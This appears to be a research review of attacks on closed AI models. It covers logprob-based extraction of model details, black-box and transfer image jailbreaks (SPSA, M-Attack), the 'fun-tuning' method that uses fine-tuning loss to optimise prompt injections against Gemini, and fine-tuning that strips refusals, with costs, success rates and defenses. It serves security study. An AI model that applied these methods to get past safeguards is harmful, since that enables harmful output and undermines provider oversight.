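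*Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, a poster by Zhang, Rando and colleagues at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, showed that twenty logprobs can also reveal how precisely a provider's system stores its logits. Computers can store a number in 32 bits, or in 16 or 8 to save memory and time. Formats with fewer bits are less precise because they have fewer possible values.

Logprobs don't fall on the values that a 16-bit format can represent, because the softmax calculation shifts all the logits by the same amount. But an attacker can search for that shift and undo it. For example, adding 2.408 to the toy logprobs −0.408, −1.408 and −2.408 gives 2, 1 and 0. If a single shift moves 20 real logprobs onto values the format can represent, that is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

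Using one API call per reading, Zhang and colleagues concluded that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 used 32-bit logits, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used BF16, a 16-bit format. A competitor might learn a little from this about how a company runs its models, but it's hard to see how it would help anyone get a harmful answer.

### What is a stolen last layer good for?

The most immediate use of the last layer is to estimate a model's size. Models with a hidden dimension of 4,096 usually have about 7 billion weights, so Finlayson and colleagues guessed that GPT-3.5 Turbo used about that many for each token. They note that the total could be much higher if the model activates only some of its weights at a time. With a vocabulary of about 100,000, the last layer would contain some 410 million weights, or around 6% of 7 billion, so the other 94% would remain secret even if both guesses are right.

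Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to the layer before the last. The attack works because the last step is a matrix multiplication, which confines the outputs to a flat h-dimensional space. The earlier layers include non-linear functions, so there is no comparable flat space to find.

They also saw no immediate practical consequence of knowing the last layer. Finlayson and colleagues broadly agree, and argue that knowing the hidden dimension wouldn't help a competitor improve its own model. They mention one possible use for an attacker, which is to find tokens the model can never choose because some other token always scores higher. Putting such tokens in a prompt might cause unexpected behaviour.

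Carlini and colleagues suggested that the stolen last layer might improve other attacks, but left that question to future work. There are reasons to doubt that it would help much with jailbreaks. A gradient-based search such as GCG relies on computing how a change in the prompt affects the loss. An attacker with the last layer can compute how the loss depends on the internal vector, but not how that vector depends on the prompt, because that is determined by all the layers that are still secret. The attacker doesn't need the layer to score prompts either, because anyone who can steal it through the API can already measure the logit of "Sure" directly.

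The internal vector might make a better score than the probability of one word. Nazir and colleagues' results show that it carries a good deal of information about the prompt, even when scrambled by an unknown matrix. But recovering it takes about h logits for every candidate prompt. When h is 4,096 and each reply reveals four logits, that means roughly 1,000 queries, compared with one or two to check the probability of "Sure".

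## How much does image upload help an attacker who cannot see the weights?

An attacker who can upload images to a closed model still has no gradient to guide changes to the image. They can estimate the gradient by sending pairs of slightly different images and comparing the scores, or try a transfer attack, which uses an image optimised against a public model. Transfer attacks often make today's closed models misdescribe a picture. There is much weaker evidence that either method gets a closed model to give harmful help.

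### Why pixels are easier to optimise than words

A 336 × 336 pixel image has a red, green and blue value for each pixel, or 336 × 336 × 3 = 338,688 numbers. Each is normally a whole number from 0 to 255, so an attacker can adjust it in small steps. But text tokens can only be swapped whole, and the gradient gives only a rough estimate of a swap's effect.

Tiny changes to pixels also add up. For small changes, the effect on the loss is approximately

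change in loss ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ × δᵢ

where δᵢ is the change to value i and gᵢ is the gradient for that value. To lower the loss, the attacker moves every value in whichever direction lowers it. Suppose that one level of change in one value lowers the loss by only a millionth. Moving all 338,688 values by 16 levels would then lower it by about 5.4, which makes the target text about 225 times as likely. The approximation gets worse as the changes grow, so attackers take many small steps and recalculate the gradient each time.

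Researchers usually limit how much any one value may change, and they call this limit the perturbation size. A perturbation size of 16/255 means no value changes by more than 16 levels.

The method works very well when the attacker has the model's gradients. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked public vision-language models, which take images and text and reply in text. Every image they optimised on a model jailbroke that model within 500 optimisation steps, whether or not its developers had trained it to refuse.

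A closed API withholds the gradient because calculating it means working backwards from the loss through every layer of weights.

### Estimating the gradient from pairs of queries

The attacker could measure the gradient one value at a time by raising each value slightly, lowering it slightly and comparing the two losses. A single step on a 336 by 336 image would take 677,376 queries.

A cheaper method is simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which shifts all the values at once in a random pattern Δ. The attacker sends one image with the pattern added and one with it subtracted:

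slope along Δ ≈ [f(x + hΔ) − f(x − hΔ)] / 2h

where x is the image, f is the loss and h is a small number. Two queries are enough, however large the image is.

This saving makes each step much cruder. Take an image with only four values, whose true gradient is (3, −1, 2, −2). Along the random pattern (+1, +1, −1, +1), the slope is 3 − 1 − 2 − 2 = −2, so a step of 0.1 in that direction lowers the loss by 0.2. An attacker with the true gradient would move all four values by 0.1 in the right direction and lower the loss by 0.8. The gap widens as the image grows. With 338,688 values that all mattered equally, an average SPSA step would lower the loss by only about 1/700 as much as a true gradient step.

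In *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, Guan, Jin and Wang (2026) used SPSA to jailbreak three open models (InstructBLIP, LLaVA and MiniGPT-4) but tested no closed model. They call the attack black-box because it uses no gradients, but it needs grey-box access because it relies on the log-probability of harmful text chosen in advance.

With no limit on the perturbation and replies checked by hand, the attack succeeded on 83% of 100 AdvBench requests for InstructBLIP, 73% for LLaVA and 60% for MiniGPT-4. Optimising the images on one data-centre GPU took 10.3 hours for InstructBLIP, 19.4 for LLaVA and 29.5 for MiniGPT-4.

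They also tested smaller perturbations on a separate set of 40 harmful instructions, with GPT-4o as the judge. These are the success rates for the instructions about violence and crime:

| Open model | Clean image | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 12.5% | 75.0% | 87.5% | 81.3% | 93.8% |
| LLaVA | 15.4% | 62.5% | 67.5% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 50.1% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |

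MiniGPT-4 complied with half of these requests even with a clean image, so its safeguards were already weak. The attack also had much less effect in some other categories. On instructions about threats to humanity as a whole, LLaVA's rate rose only from 44.0% with a clean image to 44.4% at 16/255 and 50.0% at 64/255.

Guan and colleagues needed 50,000 steps to match roughly what an attack with true gradients achieved in 5,000. That is ten times as many steps, a far smaller increase than one would expect from the 1/700 figure. One reason may be that some pixels matter much more than others, which makes random patterns more informative.

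But the optimisation may have mattered less than it seems. The loss fluctuated within a range instead of falling steadily. And when Guan and colleagues measured how often each model wrote something toxic, the rate barely depended on which model they had optimised the image for. LLaVA's rate was 61.5% with images built on MiniGPT-4, 61.6% with images built on InstructBLIP and 61.4% with images built on LLaVA itself, compared with 9.2% for a clean image. If careful optimisation mattered most, the images built on LLaVA should have worked best. Any heavily distorted image might have much the same effect.

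### What the method would take on a closed API

The first problem in moving this attack to a closed model is getting a score. If the API returns logprobs, the attacker can use the logprob of "Sure", as in the searches for text prompts. But some models don't return them. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove logprob settings from any request that uses reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run without reasoning.

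Without logprobs, the attacker could have a second model rate how harmful each reply is. Guan and colleagues' program uses only the sign of the difference between the two images' scores, so a judge that could reliably pick the better image would be enough. But the images are almost identical, so the judge will usually give both replies the same rating.

Counting how often the model complies is no better. If one image gets a harmful reply 9.0% of the time and the other 9.1%, the attacker would need about 164,000 replies to each image to reduce the random error in the comparison to the size of the difference.

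Even with logprobs, the differences may be too small to measure. Guan and colleagues shifted the values by around 0.0001 for each comparison. If 0 is black and 1 is full brightness, one level in an ordinary image file is about 0.004, so both versions would round to the same picture. An attacker on a closed API would need larger shifts, which make the slope less accurate. They would also face noise in the logprobs, like the noise Hayase and colleagues measured.

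The cost depends mainly on how many tokens the provider charges for each image. According to OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, that varies with the model, the image's dimensions and the level of detail the customer asks for. A user who posted measurements in a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5 ignores the detail parameter on image inputs* (2026), was charged 2,699 to 2,888 input tokens by GPT-5.5 for an image of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels. That is one user's test, but it allows a rough budget:

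- 10,000 steps × 2 queries = 20,000 queries
- 20,000 × 2,699 to 2,888 tokens = 54 to 58 million input tokens

The input tokens would therefore cost $54 to $58 for every dollar the provider charges per million. At $5 per million, they would cost $270 to $290, plus a little for the replies. A smaller image should cost less.

This budget is probably too low for an attack like Guan and colleagues' own, which used five times as many steps and scored target texts in batches of eight. An API request normally scores one text at a time, so copying both choices would take 40 times as many queries, or 800,000. At the same token count and price, they would cost about $11,000. A determined attacker could afford that, but it's a lot to pay for a method that nobody in this study tried on a closed model, and a provider could easily notice 800,000 nearly identical images.

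### Borrowing gradients from public models

A transfer attack avoids these problems because the attacker does all the optimisation on public models and only needs to be able to upload an image to the closed model.

The best-known recent example is M-Attack, from *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The attack changes a source picture until a vision model identifies it as a second picture, the target, while a person still sees the source. It uses public versions of CLIP, a model that turns pictures into lists of numbers so that pictures with similar content get similar lists. At each step, it takes a random crop of the source, enlarges it and adjusts the pixels to bring the crop's list closer to the target's.

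The cropping helps because it makes the program put recognisable details of the target into many parts of the picture. Earlier attacks tended to produce an even haze, which closed models ignored or described as blurry. Using several versions of CLIP also helps, because a change that fools all of them is more likely to fool a model the attacker has never seen.

Li and colleagues reported attack success rates of 95% on GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 94% on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, using 100 pairs of images and a perturbation size of 16/255. The rates were lower on Gemini 2.0 Flash (78%), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (37%) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (29%).

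The closed model captioned the altered picture and the target, and the attack succeeded if a judge gave the two captions a similarity score above 0.3, which is a generous standard. This score doesn't measure whether the model produced harmful content. Li and colleagues also labelled each target with keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake", and checked how many appeared in the description of the altered picture. GPT-4o's description contained every keyword in only 13% of cases, and at least half of them in 54%.

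The same research group published a stronger version, M-Attack-V2, in early 2026 and has since tested it on this autumn's models. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the main change, which is to average the gradients from several crops at each step. The gradients from two overlapping crops had almost nothing in common, so the original program had been changing the picture in a different direction at each step.

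| Closed model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | M-Attack-V2, every keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 61% | 16% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% | 76% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 97% | 48% |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% | 98% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% | 95% | 35% |

These figures are imprecise. At the same perturbation size, Zhao and colleagues' results for Astra range from 53% to 74%, depending on the pictures, the public models and the attack's settings. The 53% comes from a test with 1,000 pairs instead of 100, so it's probably the best estimate for the standard attack.

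Since 2025, OpenAI's models have overtaken Anthropic's in resisting altered images. The original M-Attack succeeded on 98% of pictures with GPT-5 but 40% with GPT-6 Astra, while its success rate on Claude rose from 37% with 3.7 Sonnet to 85% with Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues don't identify the cause. They used different judges for the older and newer models, which may explain some of the difference, but probably not such large changes in opposite directions. For customers, this means a model's resistance to altered images can get much worse from one version to the next.

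Reasoning doesn't seem to protect a model much. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of pictures against OpenAI's o3, which can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. Sometimes o3 noticed something odd in the middle of the picture, examined it and still described the target. Li and colleagues suggest that reasoning takes place in text, after the vision component has misread the picture.

People aren't a reliable safeguard either. Zhao and colleagues asked volunteers to sort altered pictures from clean ones, and they spotted 42% of the altered ones at 16/255 and 27% at 8/255. Smaller changes are harder to spot but also less effective. With GPT-6 Astra, the attack succeeded on 44% of pictures at 8/255 and 13% at 4/255.

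The attack also takes little compute. A light version of M-Attack-V2 took about 24 seconds per picture on a single consumer graphics card. The attacker doesn't need to query the closed model until the picture is finished.

### Why a misdescribed picture is not a jailbreak

An attacker who can control what a model sees might get a banned picture past a model that moderates uploads, or mislead an assistant that shops from product photos. But the control shown in tests so far is fairly crude. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, altered chest X-rays so that models would mistake them for the ordinary photographs used as targets in the main experiment. They succeeded on 83% of the X-rays with Claude 3.7 and 97% with GPT-4o, but getting a model to mistake an X-ray for a photo of something else is very different from getting it to report a tumour that isn't there.

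To get harmful help, an attacker needs an image that changes how the model responds to a request, not only how it interprets the picture. Schaeffer and colleagues studied this in 2024 using more than 40 open models. They optimised each image so that the attacked model would answer a wide range of harmful requests, and Claude 3 Opus then judged whether the replies were both harmful and useful.

The images jailbroke the models they were optimised on, but almost no others. It made no difference whether the other model shared a vision component or a language model with the original, or whether it had any safety training. An image optimised on eight models at once jailbroke all eight, but no others.

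Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which transfer would work. Transfer partly worked between models that started from identical weights and differed only in some of their training data. The score for harmful and useful replies rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the model used to build the image. More training on the same data also weakened the effect. When an image was built on a model after one pass through its training data, the same model after three passes scored about 40% with the image, compared with 30% without an attack. They reached nearly the maximum score on a ninth model only when they attacked eight very similar models together, and even that failed when the ninth had gone through an extra stage of training.

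An outsider attacking a closed model is unlikely to have eight near-copies of it. The risk would be greater if a company built its closed model on a public one, or released open models closely related to it.

The difference between the two kinds of attack has a plausible explanation. Public and closed vision models all learn to recognise cakes and children, so a picture that looks like a cake to one may well look like a cake to another. But whether a model refuses depends on how its language model interprets the output of its vision component, and developers connect the two in different ways. This explanation is a guess, though it fits the finding that sharing a vision component wasn't enough.

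Guan and colleagues report "strong transferability", which seems to contradict these results, but they measured whether models continued web text in a toxic way, not whether the models gave useful help with a harmful request. For each pair of models, they also reported the result for the most effective perturbation size.

Schaeffer and colleagues stress that transferable image jailbreaks may still be possible. They tested only open models, most of them weaker than today's, and they wanted one image that would work for many requests. An image made for a single request might transfer better. They also mention that Bailey and colleagues tried to make transferable images for purposes other than jailbreaks, using two models, and failed too. That failure is relevant to prompt injection, where an attacker typically wants the model to take a specific action, not just give a wrong description.

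Some image attacks involve no pixel optimisation. Guan and colleagues describe earlier work by Gong and colleagues, who wrote harmful requests as text in an image to get past safety training. Such an attack needs no gradients or score, and its success depends on how well the developer has trained the model to refuse harmful requests in images.

### What happens to an image before the model sees it

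Providers often change an image before passing it to the model. According to OpenAI, a setting called "detail" controls this processing, and the size of the shrunken image depends on both the model and the setting.

Shrinking an image can destroy a perturbation. If an attacker changes four neighbouring pixels by +16, −16, +16 and −16 levels, and the provider averages them into one, the changes cancel out, but broader patterns survive. M-Attack's perturbations are probably harder to remove this way because the method enlarges a different crop at each step, so the pattern has to work at several scales.

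But shrinking can also help an attacker. Suppose a program reduces an image to a quarter of its width and height by keeping one pixel from every block of 16. The model receives only those pixels. An attacker who knows which pixels the program keeps could use them to hide an instruction that a person looking at the full-size image wouldn't notice. Averaging the pixels in each block instead makes this harder.

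OpenAI recently began shrinking uploaded images less. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* explains that the model keeps an image's original dimensions when the customer sets detail to "original" or "auto". The newer GPT-6 guide adds that, for GPT-5.6, OpenAI still scales down images with more than 65,535 pixels on either side and rejects any that would exceed 30,000 patches, the small blocks into which the model divides an image.

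Providers have a good commercial reason to keep images at full size. OpenAI's *Getting the Most out of GPT-5.4 for Vision and Document Understanding* uses the example of a handwritten insurance form, where small email and phone fields are among the first details to become unreadable when the image shrinks.

The change should make fine perturbations in large images more likely to reach the model intact, but an attacker can no longer rely on OpenAI's shrinking to reveal a hidden instruction. A developer's own software might still shrink the image before sending it. The change probably makes little difference to attacks like M-Attack, since Li and colleagues used pictures of only 224 by 224 pixels, far below these limits.

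Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 and GPT-6 models but not GPT-5.6, and they didn't compare detail settings, so their experiments don't measure the effect of the change. They tested two other kinds of processing on older models: JPEG compression, which discards fine detail to make files smaller, and purification, which adds noise to a picture and then uses an image generator to clean it up.

| Processing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 |
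|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 67% | 97% |
| JPEG compression | 97% | 68% | 82% |
| Light purification | 72% | 20% | 56% |
| Heavy purification | 7% | 6% | 8% |

JPEG compression barely helped as a defense, except on Gemini. Heavy purification stopped nearly every attack, but Zhao and colleagues note that at this strength it comes close to generating a new picture. A provider that purified every upload this heavily would risk erasing the small print on an insurance form or replacing it with generated text.

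## How can a fine-tuning service leak the signal that the chat interface hides?

A fine-tuning service reports a training loss, which depends on how likely the model finds the answers in the customer's examples. If the training barely changes the model, that loss describes the original model, and the customer learns roughly the log-probability that the chat interface withholds. In late 2024, Labunets and colleagues used this leak to write prompt injections for Google's Gemini models, an attack they called fun-tuning.

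### Training that changes almost nothing

In the simplest kind of training, each step changes every weight like this:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Many services let the customer choose the learning rate. If the customer sets it close to zero, the weights stay practically the same, but the service still reports the loss.

Suppose a customer fine-tunes the toy model on a prompt with C as the wanted answer. The service reports a loss of 2.408, so the original model gives C a probability of e^−2.408, or 0.090. The customer learns this even if the API returns no logprobs and the model never picks C.

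A fine-tuning service's training loss can be more useful to an attacker than a chat API's short list of logprobs, because it gives one number for the whole of any answer the customer writes. Google's enterprise platform, Vertex AI, returned average logprobs, but only for replies that Gemini had generated, and an attacker needs a score for a reply that Gemini isn't giving yet.

Unlike attacks that retrain a model to stop refusing, fun-tuning leaves the model almost unchanged, and the attacker has no use for the fine-tuned version.

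### A noisy loss in the wrong order

Google didn't document how it calculated the loss. Labunets and colleagues compared it with the average logprobs from Vertex AI, assuming that both services ran the same model. The loss followed the logprob of the answer closely, apart from an extra amount that varied from prompt to prompt:

training loss ≈ K(prompt) − logprob of the answer

They couldn't identify K. One possibility they mention is that Google counted the tokens of the prompt as well as those of the answer.

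K is a problem because the attacker compares different prompts for the same answer. One prompt might get a lower loss because it makes the answer likelier, or only because its K is lower. Across ten open-ended questions, the loss and the logprobs correlated almost perfectly once the answers were long. This is limited evidence that the loss can guide an attack, because the ten questions had little in common and a search has to rank prompts that differ by a single token.

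In a second experiment, closer to the real task, Labunets and colleagues took three trivia questions with short answers and made ten versions of each by adding a random token. They then checked whether the version with the lowest training loss was also the one that made the answer most likely. Over 100 repetitions per question, it was usually among the best few versions, though not always the best, which is enough for a search to work with.

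Starting a job could take several minutes, so Labunets and colleagues tested 1,000 candidate prompts in each one. They also had to work out which loss belonged to which prompt, because Google's service shuffled the examples and returned the losses in the shuffled order. The shuffle was the same every time for a dataset of a given size, so they had to work it out only once. Their reconstruction put 7–8% of the losses in the wrong place, which made the search slightly noisier.

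### How well it worked on Gemini

The main test used 40 handwritten prompt injections from PurpleLlama, a set of security benchmarks from Meta. An injection succeeded if Gemini followed it instead of doing what the user asked. Labunets and colleagues kept each injected instruction as written and searched for 20 tokens to put before it and 20 to put after it. GPT-4o judged the replies by stricter rules than the benchmark's own, and an attack counted as a failure if Gemini told the user about the odd instruction.

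They also repeated the whole search with random numbers in place of the training losses, a kind of control that Andriushchenko and colleagues' logprob study lacked.

| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten injection alone | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search with random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
| Search with training losses | 82.0% | 65.3% |
| Time per injection with training losses | 15 hours | 60 hours |

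So the training loss accounts for only about half of the improvement, or eight or nine extra successes per model on 40 injections. The search with random numbers did well partly because it still tried a new prompt on Gemini in each of 45 rounds and kept the best. For 15 of the injections, both searches also started with a phrase telling Gemini to follow the new instruction, which probably helped.

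Success depended heavily on the injection's goal. Attempts to send users to a phishing site for a password reset worked about 20% of the time on 1.0 Pro and 10% on 1.5 Flash. Attempts to give users a false output for some code worked 80% of the time on 1.0 Pro but 40% on 1.5 Flash. All other types succeeded more than 60% of the time on both models. The judge scored only Gemini's written replies, so these figures don't measure how often an assistant with access to someone's email would act on a hidden instruction.

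Each injection took 90 fine-tuning jobs. Google didn't charge for these at the time, so Labunets and colleagues paid only for the replies they used to test the prompts. Those cost 18 cents per injection on 1.0 Pro and 2 cents on 1.5 Flash, and the whole study cost less than $10. Time is a bigger obstacle. At 60 hours each, 40 attacks on 1.5 Flash would take 100 days one after another, though an attacker could run several at once.

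Google had reported much lower success rates, between 0% and 9%, for optimised injections against 1.5 Flash, even though it had internal access and used 15 million queries. But Google wanted injections that would work in many situations and make the model disclose sensitive information, whereas Labunets and colleagues tailored each injection to one situation.

### Crafting on one account, attacking another

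The attacker needs the fine-tuning service only to write the injection. The victim can be anyone whose assistant runs on the base model. A company can't protect itself by avoiding fine-tuning, because the leak is in the provider's service.

A real attacker would also often have to guess the wording of the developer's instructions and the user's question. The search scored each candidate together with both, and the test then used the same instructions and question. Labunets and colleagues didn't measure how much a wrong guess matters. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection in long documents, treats injections optimised for one context and reusable ones as separate attacks for much the same reason.

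They did test what happens when the victim uses a different version of Gemini:

| Built on | Tested on | Handwritten injection alone | Random numbers | Training losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Flash | 29.5% | 45.0% | 56.0% |
| 1.0 Pro | 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 53.0% | 63.5% |
| 1.0 Pro | 2.0 Flash | 45.5% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.0 Pro | 42.5% | 69.5% | 73.0% |
| 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 31.5% | 55.5% | 60.5% |
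| 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 48.0% | 85.5% | 89.0% |

Injections built with the training loss transferred well to other models, but so did those built with random numbers. For injections built on 1.5 Flash, using the loss instead of random numbers raised the success rate on another model by at most five percentage points at its default settings, and by at most 8.5 points when Labunets and colleagues set the model to always pick the most likely token. They suspect that 2.0 Flash is better at following instructions, including the attacker's. The loss helped much more when the target model was nearly the same as the one used to build the injections. On another release of 1.0 Pro, injections built with the loss succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 64.5% for those built with random numbers.

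These models are now old. Google DeepMind (2025) has since described training Gemini on a large set of automatically generated injections so that it learns to ignore them, and newer versions may resist this attack better.

### Google's limits on learning rate and batch size

Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025, Google set a minimum learning rate of 0.001 in the Gemini API, although it described this change as "capping the learning rate". The API had previously accepted values that were effectively zero. Google also set a minimum batch size of four.

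Because of the first limit, the model changes during the job. All of the attacker's candidates have the same wanted answer, so the model gets better at producing that answer as it trains on them. A candidate near the end of the job may get a lower loss than one near the beginning, even if it's a worse prompt.

The Gemini API reported one average loss per batch, which is the group of examples the service processes before it updates the weights. In the toy search for C, the original prompt and its three edits had losses of 2.41, 1.96, 1.18 and 0.60. With a batch size of one, the attacker sees all four losses and picks the last prompt. With a batch size of four, they see only the average, 1.54, and can't tell which prompt was best.

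Labunets and colleagues had doubted that a provider could solve the problem this way, because honest customers use the same settings. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* explains that a lower learning rate can make training slower but more stable, and the best value depends partly on the size of the dataset. In a Google developer forum post about a stalled job, a customer named Michael describes trying a longer training run at a rate of 0.0002, which the new minimum would have ruled out.

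The batch limit ruled out the example in Google's *Fine-tuning tutorial*, which used a batch size of two. The limit matters most to customers with very little data. With 20 examples, a batch size of one gives 20 updates per pass through the data, while a batch size of four gives five. Averaging the loss across a batch also makes it harder to spot a mislabelled example by its unusually high loss.

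Still, most customers probably lost little. OpenAI recommends starting with the default settings, and anyone who does that would rarely run into either limit.

Labunets and colleagues also doubt that providers can catch the attack by inspecting training jobs. A filter for harmful content could easily miss an injection whose only aim is a wrong summary, and they say that their jobs looked no different from ordinary ones. That claim seems too strong, because a job with 1,000 nearly identical prompts, a single target answer and a learning rate too low to teach the model anything would be unusual for an honest customer. A provider could look for that combination.

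Google's limits had little time to be tested. According to Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, the API has had no model that customers can fine-tune since the company deprecated Gemini 1.5 Flash-001 in May 2025, a few weeks after the change. Google doesn't mention security in the notice and promises that fine-tuning will return. Meanwhile, it offers fine-tuning on Vertex AI.

### Do other services leak in the same way?

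Fun-tuning requires a learning rate low enough to leave the model nearly unchanged, a loss for each example, and an order of examples that the customer can work out. Labunets and colleagues compared several services in April 2025 and concluded that the settings of some did not, or until recently did not, rule out the attack. But they published results only for Gemini, and the reviewers who accepted the paper for a 2025 security conference listed this as their only concern.

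OpenAI's reported loss would be an even cleaner signal than Google's, judging by *OpenAI finetuning metrics: what is going on with the loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The post describes experiments that trained GPT-4.1 to answer with the names of colours. The reported loss was the ordinary loss, averaged over the answer and two extra tokens that OpenAI doesn't document. If the model is almost certain of those two tokens, a one-token answer with a logprob of −2.408 gets a reported loss of 2.408 ÷ 3, or 0.803, and the customer can multiply by three to undo the averaging. There is no sign of an unexplained K. The experiments didn't test attacks or longer answers.

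It is less clear whether an attacker could have used this signal. Labunets and colleagues were trying their method on GPT-4 models around January 2025 when OpenAI began rejecting learning-rate multipliers below 0.00001. (A multiplier scales a default rate that the provider chooses.) They hadn't reported anything to OpenAI and don't know why it made the change. They give no success rates for those models, so it is unknown whether that minimum is high enough to spoil the signal.

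It will soon matter less. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027.

Other services still offer some of the same controls. Microsoft's *Create a fine-tuning job* describes a seed that customers can set to make a job reproducible, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes a learning-rate multiplier. Neither setting alone is enough for an attack. In the April 2025 comparison, Vertex AI set the batch size for the customer, and Amazon's service for fine-tuning an Anthropic model required a multiplier of at least 0.1, which would make it much harder to run training that leaves the model unchanged.

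No independent team seems to have repeated fun-tuning on Gemini or any other model. In August 2026, *LongPIBench* still said that optimised prompt injection typically requires white-box access.

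## How does fine-tuning remove safeguards, and what does training on images add?

An attacker can fine-tune a closed model until it answers requests it used to refuse. In 2023, this took ten examples and cost less than 20 cents on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers have since done it to newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, usually with little sign that the models lost general ability. Training on images can also weaken refusal, but the evidence comes from open models.

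Unlike fun-tuning, these attacks depend on changing the model's weights.

### Why a little training can undo refusal

A language model learns most of what it knows in pre-training, by predicting a very large amount of text. Developers later teach it to refuse, first by training it on examples of good answers and then with methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which penalises harmful replies. The model learns to withhold some answers, but much of the knowledge behind them stays in the weights. That is why prefilling an agreeable opening worked so well on Claude 3 Opus.

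Fine-tuning can make the agreeable opening the model's own first choice. Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with either "Sorry" or "Sure", whose logits are 4 and 0. The probability of "Sure" is then only 1.8%. A customer now trains the model on an example whose answer starts with "Sure". To reduce the loss, each step moves the two logits in opposite directions:

change in the "Sure" logit = learning rate × (1 − p)

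change in the "Sorry" logit = −learning rate × (1 − p)

where p is the current probability of "Sure". (Real training changes the weights, which in turn change the logits, but the toy version can skip that stage.) With a learning rate of 1, three steps are enough:

| Steps | "Sure" logit | "Sorry" logit | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 3.02 | 11.5% |
| 2 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 43.4% |
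| 3 | 2.43 | 1.57 | 70.4% |

The push is strongest at the start, when the model is most likely to refuse, because 1 − p is largest then. A much firmer refusal therefore takes only slightly more training to remove. With starting logits of 8 and 0, "Sure" would open about one reply in 3,000, and training would need only two more steps to reach the same point.

These fine-tuning steps can leave most of the model's knowledge of chemistry or programming largely intact, because the loss on a handful of examples hardly depends on it.

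In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that models fine-tuned to answer a few harmful requests also answered others that weren't in the training set. A likely explanation is that a model uses many of the same weights to refuse a question about malware as to refuse one about fraud, so training that weakens one refusal also weakens the other. Qi and colleagues themselves conclude that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model.

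### Ten examples for GPT-3.5, 340 for GPT-4

Qi and colleagues trained two models on harmful requests paired with harmful answers, going through the examples five times. They sent each model 330 different requests that broke OpenAI's or Meta's usage policies. GPT-4 rated every reply from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that got a 5.

| Harmful examples | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
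|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 88.8% | 50.0% |
| 50 | 87.0% | 80.3% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 80.0% |

Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten examples updated its weights five times. Those five updates removed refusals from half the replies, even though Meta had used thousands of examples or more to train the model to refuse.

OpenAI's API let the researchers choose only the number of passes through the data, so the attack on GPT-3.5 needed no special control over the training.

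In *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on 340 examples, using early access that OpenAI gave outside researchers as part of a test of its safeguards. The share of harmful replies to 59 test requests rose from 6.8% (four requests) to 94.9% (56), although many people had expected GPT-4 to be harder to break. The four requests that the original model had answered were mild, such as one for tax advice. The researchers drew the test requests from the same collections as the training examples, which probably helped the attack succeed.

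Of 16 harder requests, the fine-tuned model answered ten when asked directly and the other six after a short conversation that made it more compliant. The original GPT-4 still refused those six after the same conversation.

Zhan and colleagues put the total cost at under $245, most of it for writing the requests. They estimated the training cost at $63 because OpenAI had no public price for fine-tuning GPT-4.

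The answers in the training set were generated by an uncensored version of Llama 2 70B, a weaker model than GPT-4. Training on them hardly changed GPT-4's abilities. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, went from 82.0% to 81.3%, and its score on a set of school maths problems went from 37% to 35%. The largest drop on any of the five tests was three percentage points. If GPT-4 had simply learned to imitate the answers, its scores should have fallen further towards Llama's. So the examples had mostly changed GPT-4's willingness to answer, and it could still draw on its own knowledge when it did.

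### Harmless examples can weaken refusal too

Qi and colleagues also trained the models on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of ordinary instructions and answers. After a single pass through Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9%. The starting rates differ because each collection came with its own standing instructions to the model. Llama-2's rate rose from under 1% to 16.1% with Alpaca and 12.1% with Dolly.

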